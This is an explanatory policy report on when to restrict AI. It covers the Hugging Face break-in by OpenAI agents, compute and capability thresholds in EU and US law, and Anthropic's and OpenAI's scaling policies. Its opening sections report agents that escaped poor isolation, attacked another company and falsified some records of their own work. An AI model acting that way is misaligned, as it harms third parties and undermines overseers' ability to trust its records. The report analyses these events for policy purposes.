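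Even the size of the problem depends on which agents one counts. At most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack, but well over half of those in contact with other agents did.

In the same investigation, the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work, and they extensively researched how to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. If agents can alter the record of a test, reading that record, as METR did with GPT-5, becomes a weaker safeguard.

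The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the report mentions every removal that was important to its conclusions. There were more than a thousand very long records, too many for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their wording, though they stand by their findings.

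People drew very different conclusions from these facts. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, according to Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (2026). Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed and, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, added that it might be the last warning anyone gets. The security engineer Marius Horatau found the story much more boring. His *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) blames poor isolation, because OpenAI took agents trained to find and exploit weaknesses and ran them in an environment that nobody had designed for hostile code. Security engineers have dealt with that problem for over thirty years, and they add further layers of defence because they assume the first will fail.

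The attack did not reveal a new level of skill either. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. In terms of the opening calculation, someone who already thought models could do this should barely change that estimate after the attack.

The incident is evidence of how agents behave when they cannot succeed honestly. Horatau's explanation covers how they got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked another company once they could. Better isolation would have stopped this attack without changing the agents' tendency to behave this way. So the incident was both a fixable security failure and a warning. How serious the warning is depends on where the tendency came from. If it came from one faulty round of training, OpenAI can probably remove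 it, but if it is a common result of training models to score well, other developers' agents are likely to have it too.

Nobody outside OpenAI could settle that in August 2026, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's planned remedies. METR has since called for independent inquiries that would trace the misbehaviour in such incidents to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A government that responded sooner would have to choose between the two explanations without knowing which was right.

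### GPT-2 and the supposed false alarm

People who doubt such warnings often recall OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a model announced in February 2019 that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

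GPT-2 did little known harm, so the restriction fits the definition of a false alarm. It was a very mild one, because the public waited only nine months for a text generator, and two graduate students had built a similar model by August. Much stronger later models did make convincing fake text cheap to produce, so OpenAI arguably foresaw the right kind of harm but expected it from too early a model.

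The outcome is also weak evidence of whether the company was right to be cautious. An official who restricts a model on a 19% chance of danger should expect it to prove harmless about four times in five, and may still be following the best policy. To show that a threshold is too low, critics would need a series of cases in which the false alarms together did more damage than the limits prevented.

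Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. Hospital staff learn to ignore a sepsis alert that is usually wrong, and the public may likewise stop listening to AI companies. If so, C should include this loss of trust as well as the delay, and the threshold for acting should be higher. How much higher is unclear, because nobody has measured how much the GPT-2 case damaged trust in later warnings.

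### Why gradual change is easy to miss

Some dangers emerge without a test result or an incident. AI models mostly improve in small steps, and experiments on climate change suggest that people underrate gradual change. For *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake used for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs.

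People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, and those who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6, a moderate difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The lake group even thought that temperatures had risen more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. The result held up with data from five real lakes, and also when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures.

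A follow-up with 398 people suggests a reason. The researchers generated lake-freezing and temperature data with a constant rate of change, so neither contained a sudden shift. Even so, 73% of those who saw a lake graph said there was one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. A statistical model the researchers built to detect sudden shifts optimally made the same mistake. A lake that used to freeze most years but now rarely does seems to have changed, whereas a slightly warmer winter looks like ordinary variation.

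A graph of rising time horizons is like the temperature graph. A statement that a model has crossed a capability threshold (defined by what a model can do) is like the frozen lake, so it would probably get more attention for the same underlying improvement. It might also mislead people into thinking that nothing important changed before the model crossed the threshold.

This evidence is limited. A rating of 6.6 out of 10 does not mean that people failed to notice, and Liu and colleagues measured opinions about a graph, not willingness to act. The problem may be worse outside the laboratory, because people are not shown a graph. The researchers cite a Florida survey in which many residents could not detect a five-year rise in local temperature, and their sense of the risk was more closely related to their politics than to local temperatures.

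Yes-or-no measures can hide change as well as exaggerate it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the number of people who finished showed no benefit from AI, and the benefit appeared only when the researchers tracked intermediate steps. A regulator who waited for the first beginner to complete a dangerous procedure would have missed these early signs of progress.

### Will there be a fire alarm?

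Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will be so clear that everybody agrees to act. The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students completed a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When students sat in groups of three, only three of the eight groups reported it. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the figure fell to 10%.

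If each member of a group had behaved as people do alone, at least one of the three would almost always have spoken up:

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

The actual figure was three groups in eight, or 38%. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so people stay calm while they check how others are reacting, and everybody sees only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

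Yudkowsky expects plenty of smoke but no alarm before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Experts are poor judges of how far off a technology is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later. Milestones do not resolve the doubt either, because people also learn from each one that the task was easier than they had thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learnt more about chess than about how close general intelligence was. Yudkowsky writes that the smoke "is always going to be arguable", so anyone who waits for general agreement will act too late.

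Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react. But Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes, or that people need one before they act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, and the person sitting with actors still stayed put. Grace argues that people usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence and discussion build up. A few speak early and accept the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. Grace points to the ozone layer and to the DNA experiments of the 1970s, where concern spread from a few scientists to many without any single event that convinced everyone.

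The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in supports Yudkowsky on one point. The company responsible called it a warning shot, but within days a security engineer argued that it was not really about AI. The reaction also fits Grace's account, because a disputed sign can still change some minds and the process does not require everyone to agree. Yudkowsky and Grace differ most over whether that process can finish in time. Governments took four years to restrict CFCs in spray cans and much longer to deal with other uses. At the current rate, AI models would be able to complete tasks about ten thousand times as long after four years. Grace concedes that the usual process does not look obviously adequate for the problem.

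Her most useful point is that fire alarms are designed signals, not natural ones. Somebody chose how much smoke should set them off, and somebody else decided that everyone must leave when they ring. A person who writes such a rule long before any fire does not look frightened, and people who leave when the alarm rings are only following it. Similarly, a government or company could choose a test result in advance and decide how to respond to it, without waiting for an event that convinces everyone.

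Whoever builds the alarm still has to decide how sensitive to make it. Yudkowsky cannot recall ever leaving a building for a fire alarm and finding that there was a fire. People put up with false alarms because ten minutes outside is a tiny inconvenience compared with the harm of staying in a burning building, so even a very small chance of fire justifies leaving. Closing the building for a year would require far better evidence.

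## Where could the line be drawn?

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed five main kinds of threshold for deciding when to start limiting AI. They differ in who can check them, how early they trigger and which errors they tend to produce.

| What the threshold uses | Who can measure it | When it triggers | Typical false alarm | Typical missed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, perhaps the data centre's owner | Before training starts | A large but harmless model | A small, efficient, dangerous one |
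| Measured capability | The developer, or outsiders with access | Once there is a model to test | A model that passes easy tests but is little use in practice | A model that hides its ability |
| Estimated risk | Expert assessors | Whenever they make an estimate | A safe model with pessimistic assessors | A dangerous model with optimistic ones |
| Observed harm | Victims, investigators, the developer | After the damage | An accident with some other cause | The first disaster, or a slow one |
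| Extent of use | The company running the model | After release | A popular, harmless model | A dangerous model with few users |

### Why the laws count computation

Existing laws start from training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

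California's SB 53 sets the figure ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes any further training the developer does after the original run. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

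New York's law now uses the same two tests, according to the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The original Senate bill also included a test of whether the computation cost more than $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

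Passing any of these figures brings extra duties, not a ban. Some proposed treaties would go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a figure above which nobody could train a model. The lowest is 10^24 and the highest 10^27. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so the gap between those two figures is about five years of growth:

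10^27 ÷ 10^24 = 1,000 ≈ 2^10, and 10 doublings × 6 months = 5 years

Legislators like compute partly because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it begins training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold can therefore trigger an audit before a training run, and that it spares most of the industry because only a few companies can afford runs of that size. SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions each year to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but poorly on the third. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

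A more basic weakness is that compute measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports compute thresholds but concedes that better training methods would soon make any fixed figure outdated. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year. If a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026, four years later an equally dangerous one takes:

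10^26 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^24

That is below both California's figure and the EU's.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by using more computation when it answers. The model can reason at greater length, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. None of this counts as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute rules and found that none imposes any duty based on this computation. Two companies could therefore run the same model under the same rules and get very different abilities from it. A developer might also stay under a threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers.

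According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the case for training thresholds depends on dangerous models requiring large, monitored computing clusters to train, and on all models below the threshold being harmless. The first condition would fail if developers spread training across many small sites, and the second would fail if better methods made models below the threshold dangerous.

Whether an outdated threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. That is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to pick out the leading models of the day. But a threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient, so one number can't serve both purposes. SB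 53 is aimed at the leading models, and its preamble acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

Compute is therefore best used to decide which models to examine more closely, as *Beyond Training* also concludes. The EU's lawmakers seem to have intended something similar. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the act's preamble, calls 10^25 an initial threshold and calls for measures of capability to supplement it.

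### Measuring the danger more directly

A capability threshold is closer to what people fear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one threshold as AI that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is AI that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

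These descriptions make the danger clear but don't explain how to test for it. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. The descriptions also don't define "significantly" with a number. The results of the virus laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues were consistent with anything from a hindrance to a large benefit, so a developer and a regulator could both accept them and still disagree about whether the models had crossed the line.

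A threshold based on estimated risk has the advantage of counting safeguards as well as abilities. A model that knows a great deal about viruses might stay under it if the developer can reliably stop people from misusing that knowledge. The AI Futures Project's example is a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan works out that a steady 1% a month amounts to about 11% over a year. For three companies at the cap, the figure would be about 30%:

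1 − e^(−0.01 × 12 × 3) = 1 − e^(−0.36) ≈ 30%

So a limit that sounds strict could permit a lot of risk. It would also be very hard to enforce. Gan points out that a regulator would have to observe the risk itself, whereas enforcing a pause requires observing whether developers have stopped their capability research. Regulators would also be very slow to learn from experience that an estimate was wrong. If a company's true risk were 3% a month, three times the cap, it would have about a one-in-three chance of avoiding a catastrophe for three years (0.97^36 ≈ 0.33).

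Waiting for observed harm avoids most of this guesswork. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Both list four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Three apply only after someone has been harmed. The fourth applies when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

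Whether the break-in at Hugging Face would count depends on such wording. It caused no known injuries, so it would probably have to qualify as deception. OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify their records, but they did so during a test of hacking, not deception, and lawyers could argue over whether the exception applied. A government that waited for one of the clearer kinds of incident would raise few false alarms, but it would act only after somebody had been hurt, and decades late if the harm developed as slowly as asbestos disease.

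How widely a model is used matters most for harms that grow with the number of people affected, such as political polarisation or dependence on a single supplier. The European Commission's research arm has studied a model's reach as a possible criterion for systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). A company can count the users of a model it runs itself, but nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Counting customers would also miss a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover that case separately by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

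The revenue test in both laws measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not how much its models are used. A small firm with a dangerous model would therefore have lighter duties than a large firm with a safe one.

### When no single step matters

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary gradually, while thresholds draw sharp lines. It concludes that a useful threshold has to be a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

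Philosophers call this difficulty the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, yet a million grains plainly make a heap. AI developers can similarly argue that it seems unreasonable to restrict a new model when it is only slightly more capable than the last, which everybody accepted. But small increases add up over many releases. If each release raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure by 5% of its previous value, then after twenty releases the chance is about 2.65 times what it was (1.05^20).

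One remedy is to compare each model with a fixed baseline instead of with its predecessor. The American laws require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. A developer could therefore still argue, step by step, that each change is too small to count.

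The usual reply to the paradox is that a legal limit can be useful even if nothing changes abruptly at that point. A driver at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 30, and nobody matures overnight at the age of consent. A town could reasonably set a limit of 25 or 30 on a residential street, but it couldn't defend 5 or 90. Countries likewise choose different ages of consent. The exact number is arbitrary only within a range, and having one is useful because people know what is legal and the police can tell who has broken the law.

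The decision rule from the previous section shows why a small misplacement does little damage. Suppose a government counts a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a missed warning as a loss of 9, so that its line belongs at a 10% chance of danger, but it mistakenly puts the line at 12%. A model with an 11% chance of danger then gets through, and the extra expected loss is:

(0.11 × 9) − (0.89 × 1) = 0.99 − 0.89 = 0.10

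If the line is at 40% instead, a model with a 39% chance of danger gets through, and the extra loss is:

(0.39 × 9) − (0.61 × 1) = 3.51 − 0.61 = 2.90

The second mistake is 29 times as bad. Close to the right point, restricting a model and releasing it are almost equally good, so a government gains little by arguing over the exact figure. It loses far more by getting the range badly wrong.

For AI, the range itself is in dispute. Towns can consult decades of crash records, whereas the treaty proposals differ by a factor of a thousand and the right figure keeps changing. Unlike a teenager facing an age limit, a company can also avoid the duties by stopping training just short of 10^26 operations. Several thresholds with gradually stricter duties, like the restricted licences some countries give new drivers before full ones, would reduce the incentive to do this.

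### Laboratory games with a hidden line

A vague danger also makes it harder for several companies or countries to hold back together. The best evidence comes from experiments on climate change, in which players pay to keep their group from crossing a dangerous threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran such a game with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and a separate €20 that they could not spend. They could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before choosing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither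 was binding.

In one version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, they knew only that a computer would later pick it at random from a range centred on 150. Ten groups played each version. The middle column of the table shows what one additional expensive chip was worth to the player who bought it, which is its €0.05 return plus the reduction in that player's expected loss.

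| Threshold (chips) | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Results for ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 were certain to avoid it, 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None were safe; 1 reduced the risk by 7% |

The middle column shows why cooperation collapses. When players know the threshold and the group is on course to reach it exactly, anyone who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one in a hundred, an expected loss of 15 cents for that player. Each player does better by keeping the euro, and when enough of them do so, the group falls short. Barrett and Dannenberg's model predicts that cooperation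 will fail once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips, and the observed failures began between ranges of 10 and 20.

The players' common interest was clear even in the version with the widest range. Each would have taken home €30 if everybody had contributed the maximum, compared with €16 if nobody had contributed anything. The loss beyond the threshold was also fixed and certain. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier paper by the same pair, found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not undermine cooperation. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies does, because it weakens the link between any one player's restraint and the outcome. It also made players less likely to keep their pledges. With a known threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, but with the widest range only 18% did.

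Better information can help if it is precise enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play ten rounds, and each player could contribute up to $4 per round. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120 in total. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these groups unexpectedly learned more halfway through.

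Nine in ten groups contributed at least $120 when they knew the threshold, compared with three in ten when they did not. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 raised the share only to four in ten. A warning that narrowed the range to $108–$132 raised the share to seven in ten, although with so few groups that difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the narrower warning increased contributions in the second half of the game.

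If AI companies behave like these players, a better estimate of where danger begins may not change their behavior until the estimate is very good. Each company can reason that its next model is unlikely to cause a disaster, and that a rival will build something similar anyway.

But cooperation on frontier AI is probably harder than cooperation in the games. Contributions in the games added up, so one generous player could make up for a stingy one, whereas a single reckless developer might cause a catastrophe however careful the others were. The students also had equal resources and gained only a few euros by keeping their money, while a company that builds a stronger model than its rivals may earn billions. However, a few companies that deal with one another repeatedly may find it easier to build trust than strangers in a laboratory.

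The players also knew that a threshold existed, but the danger from AI may rise smoothly without one. Climate researchers have had a similar debate. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that talk of tipping points makes people confuse the targets that governments choose with properties of the climate itself.

A government can announce a legal line and penalise anyone who crosses it, even though it can't make the point where AI becomes dangerous any clearer. A company then faces a known loss at a known point, as the players did in the version where most groups succeeded. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement where the natural threshold is uncertain, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on ozone. An arbitrary line can support cooperation as long as everyone knows where it is and expects a penalty large enough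 to matter. A regulator can impose that penalty within one country, but governments would have to agree on it before it could apply between countries.

### Who should choose the point?

Developers know the most about their models, and they currently make many of these choices. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to define their own capability thresholds, publish them and keep to them. Under the RAISE Act, New York can fine a company up to $1 million for its first violation of its own framework and up to $3 million for later ones. A company is less likely to break a vague or generous threshold, so the penalty also gives companies a reason to set one. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

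Independent assessors have less to gain from a lenient verdict, but they depend on developers for access, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face break-in. Assessors also have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. Whether a missed warning is three times or nine times as bad as a false alarm is a question of values, and an elected legislature has the best claim to answer it.

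Legislatures are too slow to keep a technical threshold up to date, so some have looked for ways to delegate the job. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would have set the first compute threshold at 10^26 and let a new state agency set it from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 gives officials less power, since the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. The EU has delegated more, and the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament.

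It would probably work best for legislatures to decide how much risk is acceptable and what happens when a model reaches that line, and for regulators to turn that decision into a measurable figure and revise it. Assessors would then test individual models with access that developers can't withdraw. The regulator needs enough staff to do its part. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Experts and EU governments had also urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, but it had not committed to doing so when Bertuzzi wrote in April.

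## What did AI companies do when they reached their own lines?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to act on thresholds they set for themselves. Each had made if-then commitments, which are promises to apply specific safeguards if a model reaches a given threshold. For example, a developer might promise that if a model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until filters block requests for that help and criminals would struggle to steal the model.

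A company that waits until it has a dangerous model to choose its safeguards has to choose when the product is finished and rivals are close behind. Promising safeguards early lets companies decide before anyone knows whose launch the safeguards will delay. Early promises are also easier to agree on, because someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away gives up little by promising safeguards for them.

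Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In February 2026, it explained that it had hoped its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, other companies would copy the policy, and governments might turn it into law (Anthropic, 2026). It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act too, and that governments would be ready to help by the time models reached the highest thresholds, which no company could handle alone.

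The first two hopes largely came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require them. The other two depended on the evidence convincing outsiders, and Anthropic concluded that it mostly had not.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The original policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause developing stronger models, delay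 their release, or both, whenever it could build them but could not yet provide the required safeguards.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps its most notable part. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own to do so.

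*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out, however, that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

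The first real test came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. By then, Anthropic's policy required it to show that a new model was well below each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic could not yet show this for chemical and biological weapons, so it released Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic stated that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

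One safeguard used classifiers, AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, to block a narrow class of material about weapons. Another limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model. A frontier model is a very large file, so a thief who has to copy it slowly is more likely to be caught before finishing. Anthropic reported that the classifiers moderately increased its computing needs. It also said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

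This was close to the kind of early limit that Collingridge favoured. Customers still got the model. If the alarm was false, the company would have used some extra computing and wrongly blocked a few questions, and it could reverse the decision.

Anthropic had also made the policy easier to meet beforehand. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, but in March 2025 it dropped that promise, calling it needlessly complex. In the month it released Opus 4, it narrowed the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop, leaving out employees who could access the systems that run the model. It reasoned that an attacker was more likely to get around the filters than to steal the model.

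The post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken a promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 was a level 3 model. Anthropic had added safeguards because it was unsure whether the model had reached that level, and this uncertainty also made it hard to tell which of its other promises applied.

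### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it added that that ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only the next one up, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already begun writing reports on sabotage by its models, which cover some of the same material. METR examined a related part of Anthropic's first general risk report. Its *Review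 of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

Version 3 also dropped the promise to pause, and Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was the "zone of ambiguity" described earlier, in which tests establish neither safety nor danger. Anthropic could add its own safeguards in response to such results, but the results gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to act. The second was that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. The third was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

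In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In 2023 the company had refused to use other developers' risks as an excuse for its own, but in 2026 it treated their behaviour as a reason not to bind itself.

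Williams and Freund give a further reason, which is that the threat of a pause gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a line. The decision rule from earlier in this report shows how strong that incentive can be. Suppose a company counts a missed warning as a loss of 9. If declaring a model dangerous means adding filters, at a loss of 1, the company should do so at any chance of danger above 10%. If it means a pause, at a loss of 20, the company does better to wait until the chance of danger exceeds:

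20 ÷ (20 + 9) ≈ 69%

So a harsher consequence can make a promise weaker when the company that would suffer the consequence also judges the evidence.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. A revision in April 2026 clarified that the company may also pause in other cases, and by July Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

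The risk reports may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit danger. In August 2026 it raised one of its risk ratings after senior staff argued both sides, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That fits Williams and Freund's point about incentives, though one case is weak evidence.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had said since 2023 that it would revise the policy. It did so through its own procedures, before declaring that any model had crossed a line that would have required a pause. On those grounds, it never violated a version in force. But outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that a company can withdraw as the deadline approaches, and Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on this one. Williams and Freund note that many readers thought the pause was binding and that the company did not correct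 them.

They first saw the change as "rather negative" but came to view it more positively. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy its weaker promises but not its new reports. They add that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should, by its own argument, push harder for regulation. Anthropic did call for a global pause in June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

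In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which seems right. The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is fair about the pause, because the company gave up the part of the policy that it had itself singled out. The charge is much weaker about what the company has done with its models so far.

Anthropic made its strictest release decision after the change. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations. No threshold required this, as the company's policy had never set one for hacking. Earlier versions of the policy had listed hacking as an ability to watch, and version 3 left it out. Axios reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, and an executive described the company as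 "deliberately more conservative" about the launch.

Mythos is evidence that a company can hold back a model without having promised to. But without a stated threshold, nobody outside the company could predict the restriction, check whether it was strict enough, or tell when it should end.

### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI has had a policy of this kind, its Preparedness Framework, since December 2023. Its highest level is called Critical. A model reaches this level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached Critical until the company had worked out further safeguards, according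 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

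An incident, rather than a test result, prompted the better-known pause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack that did not involve Astra. OpenAI then stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and used the time to improve the isolation and monitoring of its research computers. After that, it resumed smaller-scale work but kept its largest planned training run on hold. The finding about Astra added another reason for caution and led to stricter rules for that model.

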